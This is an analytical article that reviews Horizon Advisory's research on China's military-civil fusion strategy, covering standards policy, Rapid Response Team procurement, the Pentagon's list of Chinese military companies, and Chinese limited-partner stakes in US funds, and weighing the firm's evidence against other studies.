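# Horizon Advisory's reports on Chinese military-civil fusion and technology acquisition

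## The firm, the Chinese policy it studies and its first argument, 2019 to 2020

Horizon Advisory is a US consultancy that studies military-civil fusion (MCF) and how the Chinese government obtains technology from other countries. MCF, its main subject, is China's national strategy for sharing technology, people, money and infrastructure between its civilian economy and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The firm's co-founders, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, do open-source analysis, using only public material, most of it in Chinese, such as government plans, company filings, academic writing and press reports. Since 2019 they have argued that Washington misreads MCF, and they have called for tighter controls on Chinese investment, research ties and trade.

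The firm was in business by March 2020, when de La Bruyère told the Senate Banking Committee that she ran its China analysis. In *Testimony of Emily de La Bruyere* (2020), she said she spent her days "buried in Chinese primary sources". The firm offered detailed knowledge of Chinese companies, the subsidies and state funds behind them, and their place in national planning. It now also sells supply-chain intelligence. Horizon Advisory's *The Chip Risk Monitor* describes a product for "decision makers" that rates microelectronics companies on the risk each one poses itself and the "contamination risk" from its network.

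Both founders are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's witness biography *Emily de La Bruyère* and Townhall's *About Nathan Picarsic*. Picarsic also manages Futura, a fund that invests in early-stage industrial innovation, so he has a business interest in a field on which the firm gives policy advice.

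Other organizations published some of the founders' work. Their first slides on military-civil fusion (MCF), *Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), came from another consultancy, Long Term Strategy Group. The Naval Postgraduate School in California published *Beijing's Innovation Strategy*, by de La Bruyère and Picarsic (2020), with a notice that the views in it were the authors' own. Their fullest definition of MCF is in *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion* (2021), a monograph from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Horizon Advisory published under its own name a 2020 series on China's plan for technical standards and a March 2020 report on Chinese planning for the world after COVID-19.

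### Military-civil fusion

Mao Zedong's government steered national resources into military industry and drew little distinction between wartime and peacetime, a policy Chinese writers call "military-civil combination". In the 1980s and 1990s, the leadership began to see civilian technology and foreign trade as sources of military strength in their own right, according to *How to Beat China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2020), an essay the founders wrote for a wider public in The American Interest. The term "military-civil fusion" appeared in the late 1990s under Hu Jintao, then vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. A Communist Party congress endorsed the strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national-level strategy in 2015. Xi then created a central commission for the policy and became its chair, according to Al Majalla's *Can China's Military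 Win the Tech War?*

Analysts with no tie to the firm also describe military-civil fusion as more than a procurement reform. Dotson (2019), in *Editor's Note for Military-Civil Fusion Issue (October 2019)*, wrote that the core of the policy is the use of civilian expertise for advanced weapons, but that the policy goes well beyond this. Elsa Kania (2023) found that parts of it copy American programmes outright, but that the whole is far more ambitious, covering data, capital and personnel as well as emergency response and mobilisation for war.

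De La Bruyère and Picarsic define military-civil fusion more broadly than the usual account, in which the two sides share inputs, as when a civilian laboratory's sensor ends up in a missile or a military satellite programme trains engineers for industry. In their Foundation for Defense of Democracies monograph, they argue that the Chinese government "also fuses outputs". They count a port abroad, a telecommunications network or a dominant share of some supply chain as an instrument of national power, even if the military never uses it, because the government can use it to put pressure on those who depend on it. If they are right, a purely commercial Chinese company can be part of a military strategy, and a policy based on a list of arms makers will miss most of the relevant companies. Their definition also leaves few large Chinese companies clearly outside military-civil fusion, and other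 researchers have defined it more narrowly.

The Senate testimony applies the definition to two vehicle makers. CRRC, a state-owned company, is the world's largest manufacturer of rail vehicles, and BYD is a private maker of electric buses and cars. De La Bruyère used Chinese annual reports and trade news to establish that each had signed a cooperation agreement with a state aerospace enterprise, and that CRRC had promised in its annual report to "implement the military-civil fusion development strategy". She also found that CRRC reported about 1.37 billion yuan in direct subsidies for 2018 in its Chinese report but only about 243 million in its English one.

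That work is useful, and few people in Washington were doing it, but its conclusions sometimes go further than the documents support. The testimony calls CRRC's state support "orders of magnitude higher" than its English reports disclose, but the two 2018 figures differ by less than a factor of six. It also says that a 113.9 billion yuan fund CRRC joined was dedicated to military-civil fusion, but the Chinese headline in its footnote says the money was for military-civil fusion "and other industries".

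### Why application might matter more than invention

The founders' first argument is about what China wants from technology. Their Long Term Strategy Group slides, prepared for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium in May 2019, contrast American and Chinese thinking. An American passage about "open innovation" describes protecting technology secrets as "less important than ever before". One Chinese quotation says that military cooperation with foreigners faces restrictions, while private business continues to absorb foreign technology with fewer of them. Another calls innovation "time-consuming, laborious, and risky" and recommends that China aim for the power to set standards instead.

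De La Bruyère and Picarsic developed this into a full argument in April 2020. They argue that original research is expensive and often fails, and that a country that starts behind may never catch up that way. But the results of other countries' research circulate freely. Chinese students work in American laboratories, Chinese funds buy stakes in American investment vehicles, and state companies form joint ventures with foreign manufacturers. China also obtains research through outright espionage. They trace official support for this to 1986 State Council regulations on digesting and absorbing imported technology, and count 677 international cooperation projects between 2001 and 2005, with about 8.4 billion yuan of investment. They argue that a government that can get inventions so cheaply does better to spend its own money on putting them to use quickly and on a very large scale.

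The paper argues that a country that starts as a technological follower need not stay behind, because of network effects, the tendency of a network to become more valuable as more people join it. Where these effects are strong, the largest network can beat a technically better one, and China has more than 1.3 billion people and a state able to settle on one national champion. The paper quotes Jiang Ailing of Dongbei University, who wrote in 2008 that a country with high market share can set the standard "even without the best technology". Whoever owns the winning network writes its rules and sees its data. Foreigners who depend on the network, or on Chinese links in their supply chains, then find it hard to cut China off from the next round of inventions, so the process can repeat.

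Most Western analysts at the time instead thought that China was copying to reach parity and would then compete by inventing, as rich countries do. If they were right, fundamental research should take a growing share of Chinese spending as the country catches up, but it need not if the founders were right.

Their main evidence was the share of Chinese research and development spending that goes to basic research. Citing China's Ministry of Science and Technology, they put it at about 10 percent, largely constant for twenty years, against "upwards of 70%" elsewhere "in particular fields". The comparison is poor because it sets a national total beside selected fields. China's National Bureau of Statistics gives a lower national share than the paper does, about 6 percent for 2019 and about 7 percent for 2024. The American share is around 15 percent. The founders were therefore right that China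 spends proportionally little on basic research, and the share has risen only slowly. But the total budget grew fast, so Chinese spending on basic research nearly doubled in yuan between those two years. The paper's remark that there had been "little concomitant increase" in basic research is true only of the share.

A second test used the national science prizes for 2018 and 2019. By the official categories, 84 awards over the two years went to basic research. The authors recoded the lists by American definitions and found only 36 basic projects among 422. The measure is ingenious, because prizes show what the state wants to reward, but it is imprecise. The paper gives no coding rules, and its total of 422 matches neither its yearly figures, which add up to 464 prizes, nor its breakdown by subject, which adds up to 455. The basic share is small whichever total is used, but a second coder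 might well have counted more than 36 basic projects.

The quotations need more caution than the numbers. The paper credits the line about innovation being laborious and risky to a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and applies it to Chinese strategy as a whole, but the line comes from a 2011 article on the Internet of Things industry. Jiang's text and the source of the much-repeated formula that "the military is for civilian use, the civilian is military" are both doctoral dissertations. Such texts show that an idea circulated among Chinese academics, not that the leadership acted on it. The official documents are more mixed. The 2006 science plan defines "indigenous innovation" to include the reworking of imported technology, as the paper stresses, but the same sentence puts original innovation first.

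Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, now sees China's research scale, rapid patenting and swift commercialisation eroding the American lead in foundational innovation. This view partly supports and partly contradicts the founders' argument. They told Washington to watch China's swift commercialisation, but they also said China was not attempting a challenge in foundational research.

Their worked example of network power was LOGINK, a logistics data platform under China's Ministry of Transport. It gathers information on vehicles, cargo, customs clearance and prices from Chinese agencies and foreign partners and shares it selectively with users. In the paper's table of the world's twenty largest ports, fourteen were linked to LOGINK or to a related Northeast Asian network. Nine of those were in mainland China or Hong Kong; the others were Busan, Rotterdam, Port Klang, Antwerp and Hamburg.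 The authors feared that the ministry could collect data on world trade, favour Chinese shippers, help the PLA Navy monitor activity at sea and withhold information from an adversary. The links are documented and the ministry clearly controls the platform, but the paper describes these uses only as possibilities and offers no case in which Beijing had used LOGINK to coerce anyone.

In 2019 the Long Term Strategy Group slides advised Washington to impose a "high-tech blockade", a phrase the founders took from Chinese writing because they believed it named something Beijing feared. The blockade would combine stricter investment review and export restrictions, tied to U.S. arms sales and security cooperation with allies. The slides also recommended isolated research environments in critical fields, proprietary data for training the AI in weapons systems, and a push to "seize winner-take-all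 future networks" before China did.

The American Interest essay added details a year later. It recommended that investment reviewers examine Chinese money that enters American funds through limited partnerships, where the investor stays in the background. It also called for a definition of critical technology broad enough to cover carbon ceramic brakes and route-planning software, and for common rules among allies, because a Chinese buyer blocked in California can try to buy in Germany.

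The founders only partly resolve a tension in this advice. The essay says the Chinese strategy "fails if the PLA loses access" to foreign technology, which makes a near-complete blockade sound decisive. But in a paper from two months earlier, de La Bruyère and Picarsic concede that much innovation cannot be protected, and that guarding what China will get anyway from the open market wastes money. They ask the Pentagon to choose what to defend by how sensitive a technology is and how feasible it is to protect, and otherwise to compete at applying technology. This position is more careful and follows better from their argument, because if inventions leak as easily as the founders say, a blockade can delay China, but the outcome will depend on who deploys the inventions.

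### China Standards 2035

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together, as when a phone from one company works on another company's network. If scale matters more than invention, standards are what turn scale into an advantage. In early 2020, the founders believed they had found China's plan to use standards this way.

The plan was China Standards 2035. Discussing the project in January 2018, the Chinese standards official Dai Hong said that global standards for new technologies were still forming and that this gave China a chance to surpass the world. The Chinese Academy of Engineering carried out the research over two years, according to China Briefing's *What is the China Standards 2035 Plan*, and a government notice reported the concluding meeting in January 2020. The founders also drew on Beijing's list of standardisation tasks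 for 2020, released that March, which called for standards in 5G, cloud computing, big data and artificial intelligence, and for more Chinese proposals to international bodies.

They read these documents as the second of two steps. Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan, aimed at the critical physical parts of world industry, and China Standards 2035 would aim at "dominance over global rules", in the words of the Senate testimony. De La Bruyère told CNBC in April 2020 that "power in the world is up for grabs." Picarsic added that the more standards Beijing defined, the more data would fall under Chinese rules on storage and access.

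The founders also claim to have been first. *Emily de La Bruyère*, a biography published by the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, where she is a fellow, describes her work as the first Western analysis to document the plan. The pair did start early, since her testimony cites an article on the standards contest that they published in summer 2019. But Chinese media had reported the plan in 2018, and other Westerners were working on the subject. *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization* (Seaman, 2020), a study from a French institute, came out in January 2020, before the firm's series. It is easier to credit the founders with helping to make the plan known in Washington than with being strictly the first to document it.

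Some specialists thought the alarm was misplaced even before a final text existed. Naomi Wilson argued in *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination* that companies adopt international standards voluntarily, that expert committees decide by consensus, and that Chinese subsidies reward the number of proposals rather than their quality. Wilson worked for a technology trade association, which had reasons to want the system left alone, but her argument challenges the founders' central idea that market size can stand in for technical merit. Andrew Polk of the consultancy Trivium China made the same point, telling CNBC that China could not dominate standards "with subpar technology" and would need more companies like Huawei. Huawei held the most 5G patents, and its influence came with a great deal of invention, which the founders' theory does not easily explain.

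De La Bruyère had told the Senate to expect the official launch in March 2020, but it came in October 2021, when the party and the State Council issued a National Standardization Development Outline. The Diplomat's *What's Behind China's New National Standardization Outline Document* (2022) calls it the first official document on China's standards ambitions for the decade. The outline, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is largely about domestic reform. By 2025, standards were to come equally from government and the market instead of from government alone, national standards were to take less than 18 months to draft, and China was to convert more than 85 percent of international standards for its own use. By 2035, the system was to be "market-driven and government-guided".

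In *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) read the outline as a nudge toward a greater role for industry. They found this shift credible because no government has enough engineers to write every standard a modern economy needs. They also reported that the 2035 project's recommendations had met "fierce resistance" from ministries and local bureaus afraid of losing their powers, which suggests that China was not a unified state carrying out a long-settled design. Yet they expected stronger companies to serve a system with the state still at its centre. The outline also named the International Organization for Standardization and the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, as places to advance Chinese standards.

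The founders were right that a national strategy was coming and that it would look abroad. But "dominance over global rules" was their own interpretation, and the published targets do not support it. The 85 percent goal could even mean that China would accept rules written by others, although Sheehan and colleagues warn in their Carnegie paper that officials can easily manipulate the figure and that foreign governments would now suspect a plan to export Chinese standards under the name of alignment. Sheehan and colleagues took the abuses seriously, especially reports that Chinese delegates had been pressured to vote for Huawei's proposals. They recommended that standards bodies tighten their voting procedures. They thought that shutting out Chinese engineers would backfire and could upend work already under way.

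## Two studies from 2021 of who takes part in military-civil fusion

By 2021, de La Bruyère and Picarsic had a theory of what the Chinese government wants from technology, but much of it relied on quotations from Chinese academics and planners. In May of that year, they published two studies based on lists. De La Bruyère wrote the first alone, collecting the technologies that a group of Chinese military offices had asked companies to supply. The second, which they wrote together, examined the companies that the Pentagon had publicly tied to the PLA.

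### What the Rapid Response Teams asked for

Rapid Response Teams look for commercial technology that the Chinese armed forces could use. The Science and Technology Committee of the Central Military Commission set up the first team in Shenzhen, China's technology hub, in 2018, and teams in Chongqing and Dalian followed. Their staff study new commercial products, partly through monthly field research, and hold demonstrations where officers can meet companies and investors. They also publish requests for technology the military needs, usually giving suppliers 6 to 12 months to deliver.

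De La Bruyère's *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (2021), published by the Naval Postgraduate School, compares the teams to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai had made the same comparison that January in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a policy brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

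De La Bruyère found 57 technology requests and six competitions, or "challenges", from 2018 to 2020, and sorted all 63 by technology. Autonomy and guidance accounted for 17 projects, and sensing and networks for another 17, together 54 percent of the total. Manufacturing had 14 and power 8. By domain, 16 projects were maritime and 14 concerned the air. She concluded that the offices connecting commercial and military innovation put information technology first, especially unmanned vehicles, the sensors they carry and the networks that gather the sensors' data.

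The individual requests are more mundane than that conclusion suggests. They include a long-range detector for fishing nets, a coating against bird strikes and a smart diving mask, along with many motors, cables and connectors. Five have "low-cost" in their titles, including one for a small air-to-surface missile. Much of the list is parts that an engineer might order for a drone or a submersible. This fits de La Bruyère's reading, but it also suggests that the teams were looking for ordinary components.

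The count has limits, some of which she acknowledges. The teams are a small programme in both money and staff, and she offers the data as an example of what open sources can yield. Each project counts once, whatever it cost. The appendix does not give the category of each request, so readers cannot check the sorting. Of the 57 requests, 37 date from the first four months of 2020 and eight from all of 2018, so the totals mostly describe early 2020.

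Her most surprising finding is that advanced algorithms and software "do not feature prominently". She suggests that the military may keep such work more secret, that the work may take longer than a rapid programme allows, or that Beijing may care about it less. But the finding depends heavily on how she sorted the projects. Her technology table has no category for software, so a request for a drone that recognises and tracks targets can only appear under another label, even though target recognition is largely a software problem.

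The challenges fit the finding even less well. By her own count, four of the six concerned collecting, processing and analysing information. One was an algorithm competition for processing satellite images, and another compared how competing algorithms performed on video of city streets. The slides for the paper, Horizon Advisory's *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (2021), repeat the finding without the three explanations, and a Pentagon official who saw only the slides could have concluded that China's military had little interest in AI.

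One of the four, the Ground Sentinel challenge of January 2020, asked entrants to analyse urban surveillance video to recognise suspicious objects, dangerous behaviour, and faces in uncontrolled conditions. The organisers favoured applicants who had already supplied ministries or provincial security systems. De La Bruyère takes this as evidence that the Chinese government fuses outputs as well as inputs, since a military office was sponsoring technology for use on civilians. The challenge does show military interest in domestic policing, but it gives much less support to the claim that civilian positions give China leverage over other countries, because surveillance in Chinese cities puts no pressure on them.

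She reads a second challenge the same way. Teams set up broadband equipment in buildings, across city blocks and in underground passages, and won points for clear video and voice and for short delays. The organisers included the PLA's Army Research Institute and two bodies under Norinco, a state arms maker. The challenge has a plainer military explanation, though, because an army that expects to fight in cities needs radios that work there.

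The teams also used a military channel to respond to a civilian emergency. On 8 February 2020 they asked for a drone that could operate in areas with COVID-19, to be delivered within five days. Three days later they asked for protective clothing that wearers could sterilise and reuse, within 20 days, and a portable system to disinfect protective equipment, within 30 days. No other request with a stated deadline allowed less than six months. De La Bruyère likens this to the Defense Production Act, the American law that lets the president direct industry in an emergency. Her data contain only requests, so they show how quickly the military wanted the equipment but not whether anyone delivered it.

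### What the PLA bought later

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote a larger study of military buying, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

The number cannot refute de La Bruyère's finding about algorithms, because the researchers selected the notices for being about AI. Such a sample doesn't show what share of the PLA's buying AI makes up. If the PLA published 10,000 notices in those two years, 2,857 would be more than a quarter of them, but if it published a million, less than 0.3 percent. To rank AI against sonar or electric motors, a researcher would have to sample from all the notices without regard to technology and then count those about AI.

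The study bears on one of her explanations, secrecy. If military buyers were publishing thousands of AI contracts by 2023, secrecy cannot have hidden all such work. But the most sensitive work may never appear in public, and the PLA's publishing habits may have changed since 2020.

It is also much better evidence than the Rapid Response Teams on who supplies the military, because it records contract awards. CSET's executive summary reports that 1,560 organisations won at least one of the contracts. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned enterprises or research institutes with defence ties, led by three of the old arms conglomerates. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies, two-thirds of which had started after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises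 or the research institutions.

Defense One (2025), reporting on the study, described JOUAV, a small company that sells vertical-takeoff drones and software that combines data from thermal sensors. A fishing crew with no military training could use them to identify ships beyond the horizon. If military-civil fusion works, it should produce suppliers like JOUAV, but the researchers wrote that it was unclear whether the policy was responsible.

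### *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion*

In her paper, de La Bruyère advised the Pentagon to screen the small companies that apply for its research money and to expand its list of Chinese military companies. A 1999 law had required the Defense Department to name, by March 2001, the Chinese military companies operating in the United States, but the department published no list until June 2020. By May 2021 it had named 44 companies without giving reasons for any. In the second study, a Foundation for Defense of Democracies monograph, de La Bruyère and Picarsic tried to supply those reasons from company websites, annual reports and Chinese press coverage.

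They sorted the companies into three overlapping groups:

- **The military-industrial conglomerates.** Ten state-owned groups build China's missiles, warships, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Nine of them have invested in a national military-civil fusion fund.
- **Builders of infrastructure and standards.** China Communications Construction Company, for example, built artificial islands in the South China Sea and in 2019 signed an agreement with the navy's eastern command on building military facilities.
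- **The "military-academic complex".** These companies pass research to the armed forces. Inspur, a cloud-computing company, has a cooperation agreement with an institute of a state military-electronics group.

Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), one of the ten conglomerates, makes fighters, bombers and missiles. The monograph traces how AVIC and its subsidiaries bought American companies, sometimes with partners. In 2011 they acquired the Alabama aircraft engine maker Continental Motors, the Minnesota aircraft maker Cirrus, and control of Nexteer, a Michigan company then fourth in the world in steering systems. Continental bought a small Texas avionics company in 2013 and two Florida turbine businesses in 2015. Also in 2015, AVIC companies acquired Align Aerospace, a Californian parts supplier, and joined an investment firm in buying Henniges, a Michigan specialist in reducing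 vibration.

The purchases are well documented. The Pentagon now lists Cirrus, Continental and Align as AVIC subsidiaries, and AVIC's chairman boasted in 2012 of having bought foreign companies. The monograph therefore has good evidence that a core military manufacturer used ordinary acquisitions to enter American aerospace. But it cites no design, process or component that passed from an American subsidiary into a Chinese military aircraft, and a maker of light aircraft may have had little that a fighter designer needed. The purchases did give AVIC an opportunity to transfer technology, and that alone could justify reviewing them.

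CRRC, whose subsidies de La Bruyère described to the Senate, is a less obvious entry on the list because it makes trains. The authors give several reasons for including it. Much rail technology has military uses, and armies move by rail. Boston bought subway cars from CRRC and could come to depend on it for parts and servicing. Military orders also let CRRC run its factories nearer to capacity, which lowers its costs and helps it underbid foreign competitors.

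Each of these points is plausible, but most would apply to any large supplier of heavy equipment. The Boston example describes possible leverage, but the monograph cites no case of CRRC or Beijing using it. A city that buys trains from one company depends on it for spare parts wherever the company is based. The important question is whether the Chinese government would order CRRC to withhold them, and the monograph has no direct evidence on that.

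The authors called the 44 companies "the tip of the iceberg" and named others they thought the Pentagon had missed. Their best example was China Poly Group, which owns the world's third-largest art auction house and builds property in California. It also exports armoured vehicles and missiles through a subsidiary that the State Department sanctioned in 2013. But they argued that adding names would never be enough, because there would always be more, and asked for a way to choose among them.

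Their introduction proposes that officials judge companies by their role in the military-civil fusion system, their capital intensity, how far the United States depends on them, and the technologies they develop. The later chapter develops every criterion except capital intensity, and the authors do not explain whether a company that needs a lot of capital should rank higher or lower. The chapter ranks companies that apply technology above those that only collect it, and favours fields in which the United States must compete, such as satellites and logistics networks. Its example of dependence is Chinese companies that refine rare earths for the magnets in American weapons.

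### The Pentagon's list in late 2026

The list has more than quadrupled since the monograph. Congress replaced the 1999 mandate with Section 1260H of a 2021 law, and the June 2026 list named 188 companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* gives the previous year's total as 134. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) lists Alibaba, Baidu and BYD among the additions, along with makers of batteries, solar panels and robots.

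The Pentagon now publishes a short legal ground for listing each company, which answers a complaint made in the monograph. The grounds in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) vary greatly in strength. JOUAV has direct ties to the PLA and is located in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. CRRC is listed only because it is indirectly owned by the commission that holds the central government's shares in state companies. The Pentagon does not call CRRC a contributor to military-civil fusion, although de La Bruyère and Picarsic had called it "a dedicated MCF player". Alibaba and Baidu are listed for indirect affiliation with the same commission and for affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Both companies strongly reject the label, as Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment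 curbs for Chinese tech firms*.

A court has already found fault with one listing. WuXi AppTec, which develops and manufactures drugs for Western companies, sued within days of the June notice, and a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction on 7 August. The judge allowed the Pentagon to relist the company if the department accurately explained its evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec in November but reserved the right to put it back.

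Another criticism in the monograph, that the list "has no teeth on its own", is still partly true. Section 1260H requires only publication, while the 1999 law let the president use emergency economic powers against listed companies, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. But Congress has since attached penalties to the list through other laws. A ban on Pentagon contracts with listed companies took effect on 30 June 2026, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), and listed biotechnology companies could also lose federal grants and research money. AFP's *WuXi AppTec sues Pentagon over blacklisting* reported few immediate legal effects for many of the other companies, although a listing can come before harsher measures.

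### How much of the Chinese economy takes part

Kania and Laskai published their CNAS brief four months before the monograph. They were responding to the Trump administration, whose secretary of state had said that the law required Chinese companies to share technology with the military. They found no such law, and argued that military-civil fusion is not new, all-encompassing, or uniquely Chinese.

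De La Bruyère and Picarsic can accept much of this. They too trace the policy to Mao, and de La Bruyère concedes that parts of it have American counterparts by comparing the Rapid Response Teams with the Defense Innovation Unit. The main disagreement is over how much of the economy takes part.

Kania and Laskai cite Chinese experts who estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010, and mostly in minor roles. Licensing rules shut out companies with foreign investors. Companies also do not always comply fully with the state's demands. When regulators demanded data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it first resisted and then handed over paper printouts. Kania and Laskai therefore read Xi Jinping's attention to military-civil fusion as a sign that earlier reforms had stalled.

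Emily Weinstein, then at CSET, agreed that the strategy was unfinished but thought its progress mattered more than how much remained to be done. In *U.S. Investment in China’s Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex*, her testimony to a congressional commission, Weinstein (2021) cited Chinese figures showing that the number of private companies qualified for defence contracts had grown from over 500 to more than 2,300 since 2013. In CSET's *Don’t Underestimate China’s Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, she warned that if this was an incomplete strategy, a successful one "could be catastrophic" for the United States and its allies.

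The two sets of figures are compatible, since a small share can grow quickly. Later contract notices support Weinstein on the trend, because hundreds of companies with no reported state ownership were by then winning repeat AI contracts from the PLA. But the notices do not show that most Chinese technology companies take part. By 2023 Kania had moved some way toward Weinstein's view, calling military-civil fusion a "consequential component" of Beijing's effort to overtake the United States.

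The 2 percent estimate does not refute de La Bruyère and Picarsic either, because it covers only companies that work for the military, while their definition also includes commercial leverage. A large company would fall outside that definition only if it had no military ties and no foreign customers, investors or suppliers who depend on it. A big domestic restaurant chain might, but it is hard to think of a large Chinese manufacturer, bank, shipping line or technology company that would.

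Such a broad definition is a poor guide to which companies to penalise, though it may describe the Chinese government's ambitions correctly. In Defense One's *A Sharper Approach to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths*, Kania and Laskai proposed easier access to global markets for Chinese companies that stay out of military work. This can work only if companies are able to stay out, and a company that counts as a participant because of its market share alone has nothing to gain by refusing a defence contract. Weinstein thought such efforts were a waste of time because outside pressure had never changed China's system. If she is right, a broad definition does less harm, since the companies were unlikely to change their behaviour under any definition.

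The four-part test only partly answers the worry about breadth. The authors accept that the category is too large to police and sensibly ask officials to start with the companies that matter most. But the test ranks companies without setting a threshold below which the government should leave them alone, and it doesn't weight its criteria. AVIC would rank near the top under any reasonable scoring, but CRRC could rank almost anywhere, depending on whether an official thinks of its trains as part of a global logistics network or as one city's subway cars. The authors also wanted the law to reach companies with no operations in the United States, which would make the category even larger.

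The Pentagon has since expanded its list much as they asked, but without the ranking. The June 2026 notice lists companies alphabetically, so AVIC, which builds fighter jets, appears two places before Baidu, which runs a search engine.

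## How foreign technology, talent and capital reach China in the work of 2022 to 2025

In 2022, De La Bruyère and Picarsic examined how foreign technology reaches the companies on the Pentagon's list in a paper on Chinese money in American investment funds. A statement to the House committee on China and a newsletter on semiconductors followed in 2023. In July 2025, De La Bruyère brought the argument together in *Innovation in the Crosshairs*, her testimony to the Senate small business committee.

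She told the senators that much of China's acquisition is "entirely licit", although the hearing paper's subtitle refers to industrial espionage. If she is right, catching more spies will not solve the problem, because Chinese companies also buy start-ups, invest in funds, form joint ventures and hire engineers, as companies everywhere do. She argues that government backing frees them from the need for a quick profit, so they can pay for strategic value that an ordinary buyer would ignore.

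She does not estimate how much of the acquisition is legal. She also classifies forced data localisation, meaning rules that make foreign companies keep data in China, as illicit in her text but licit in her table of channels.

### Espionage and the $600 billion estimate

The testimony covers espionage, by hacking or through human agents, only briefly. The one figure it gives on the subject is that Chinese technology theft costs the United States up to $600 billion a year. De La Bruyère attributes this estimate to the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private body that published it in 2017.

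The commission added up counterfeit and pirated goods, pirated software, and stolen trade secrets. For trade secrets, which made up about 90 percent of the highest total, it used a range from an earlier study rather than counting thefts. That range, 1 to 3 percent of American GDP, or $180 billion to $540 billion, was based on an analogy with other illicit activity, such as corruption and tax evasion. The total also covers theft by anyone, although the commission considered China the main offender. It is therefore a rough upper bound on a worldwide problem, and the testimony is wrong to present it as the cost of Chinese theft. De La Bruyère's argument doesn't depend on the figure, since she goes on to say that such assessments "miss the point".

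### Go Out

The founders use "Go Out", a term from Chinese policy, to describe obtaining technology abroad. In their House statement, de La Bruyère and Picarsic (2023) trace it to "Two Markets, Two Resources", a formula in official use since 1981. They take this to mean that China should gain influence over foreign markets and supplies while keeping its own relatively insulated. They also cite a Chinese account of an office that the science ministry set up in 2001 to integrate bringing in technology with companies "going out". The pairing of outward and inward channels therefore originates in China, but their reading of it as a plan to make other countries dependent relies heavily on academic articles, as their earlier work did.

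Horizon Advisory studied the limited-partner stake more closely than any other channel. In a private equity or venture capital fund, limited partners supply capital and share the returns, while the general partner chooses the companies and manages the money.

Such stakes can avoid review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that checks foreign purchases mainly for foreign control. Since a 2018 reform, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, but only if the investor gets a board seat, a role in important decisions, or access to nonpublic technical information. A passive limited partner in an American-run fund usually gets none of these.

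In *The Weaponization of Capital* (2022), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, de La Bruyère and Picarsic argue that this test is out of date. Limited partners often receive regular reports on the companies in a fund, and a government with money in many funds could combine those reports. China Investment Corporation (CIC), a state fund with nearly $1 trillion, has representatives of ministries and the central bank on its board. They think it "all but guaranteed" that CIC passes information to other agencies, but concede that what Beijing does with it "remains conjecture".

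Horizon Advisory estimates that Chinese investors took more than $7.4 billion in limited-partner stakes in American funds over ten years, which it calls a low figure. That is about a quarter of one percent of the $3 trillion that, by its account, private equity and venture funds held in 2018. The sum is weak evidence of influence over the industry, though it does not settle the matter, because even a small investor can receive a fund's reports. Horizon Advisory also counts 613 overseas deals between 2007 and 2019 by funds that CIC had backed, 177 of them in the United States. CIC might have learned about the companies in these deals, but the count does not measure how many it owned.

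The memo's examples vary in quality. TSVC, a small Silicon Valley fund that backed the video-call company Zoom in 2011, appears to raise most of its money from an arm of Tsinghua University. But the memo also includes 11.2 Capital, a San Francisco fund, on the evidence of a reported advisory link to the Chinese software company Qihoo 360. The authors could not identify that fund's investors.

The FDD memo's main example of political influence is the venture firm Sequoia Capital, which reportedly lobbied the Trump administration in favour of TikTok. Sequoia had Chinese limited partners, but it also had ties to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and a firm protecting its own investment would have lobbied in the same way. The memo's title is much bolder than its text, which calls the vulnerabilities "largely theoretical" and disclaims any attempt to prove that Chinese capital caused political or technological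 outcomes.

De La Bruyère describes the other outward channels in the testimony but gives no count for any of them. A joint venture puts Chinese and foreign staff to work on the same product, and a minority share may draw less scrutiny than a takeover. A buyer can pick up patents cheaply from a bankrupt company. A lawsuit in an American court can lead to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, though she gives no example of this. Recruiters can hire away the engineers who know how a process works. The founders' best evidence on acquisitions is still AVIC's purchases of American aircraft companies, which they documented in 2021.

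#### Terrafugia

Terrafugia, an American start-up developing flying cars, had contributed to work for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It was struggling when the Chinese car maker Geely bought it in 2017. De La Bruyère says Terrafugia has since reportedly moved some operations and intellectual property to China. According to the headline of the 2021 *Aviation International News* article she cites, the owner was moving the Transition, Terrafugia's flying car, to China.

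The move is evidence that a purchase can take a technology out of the country. It does not show that anything from the DARPA work went with it, or that the Chinese military wanted a flying car. Geely announced at the time that CFIUS had approved the deal, so if the sale was a mistake, reviewers made it after examining the deal.

#### TuSimple

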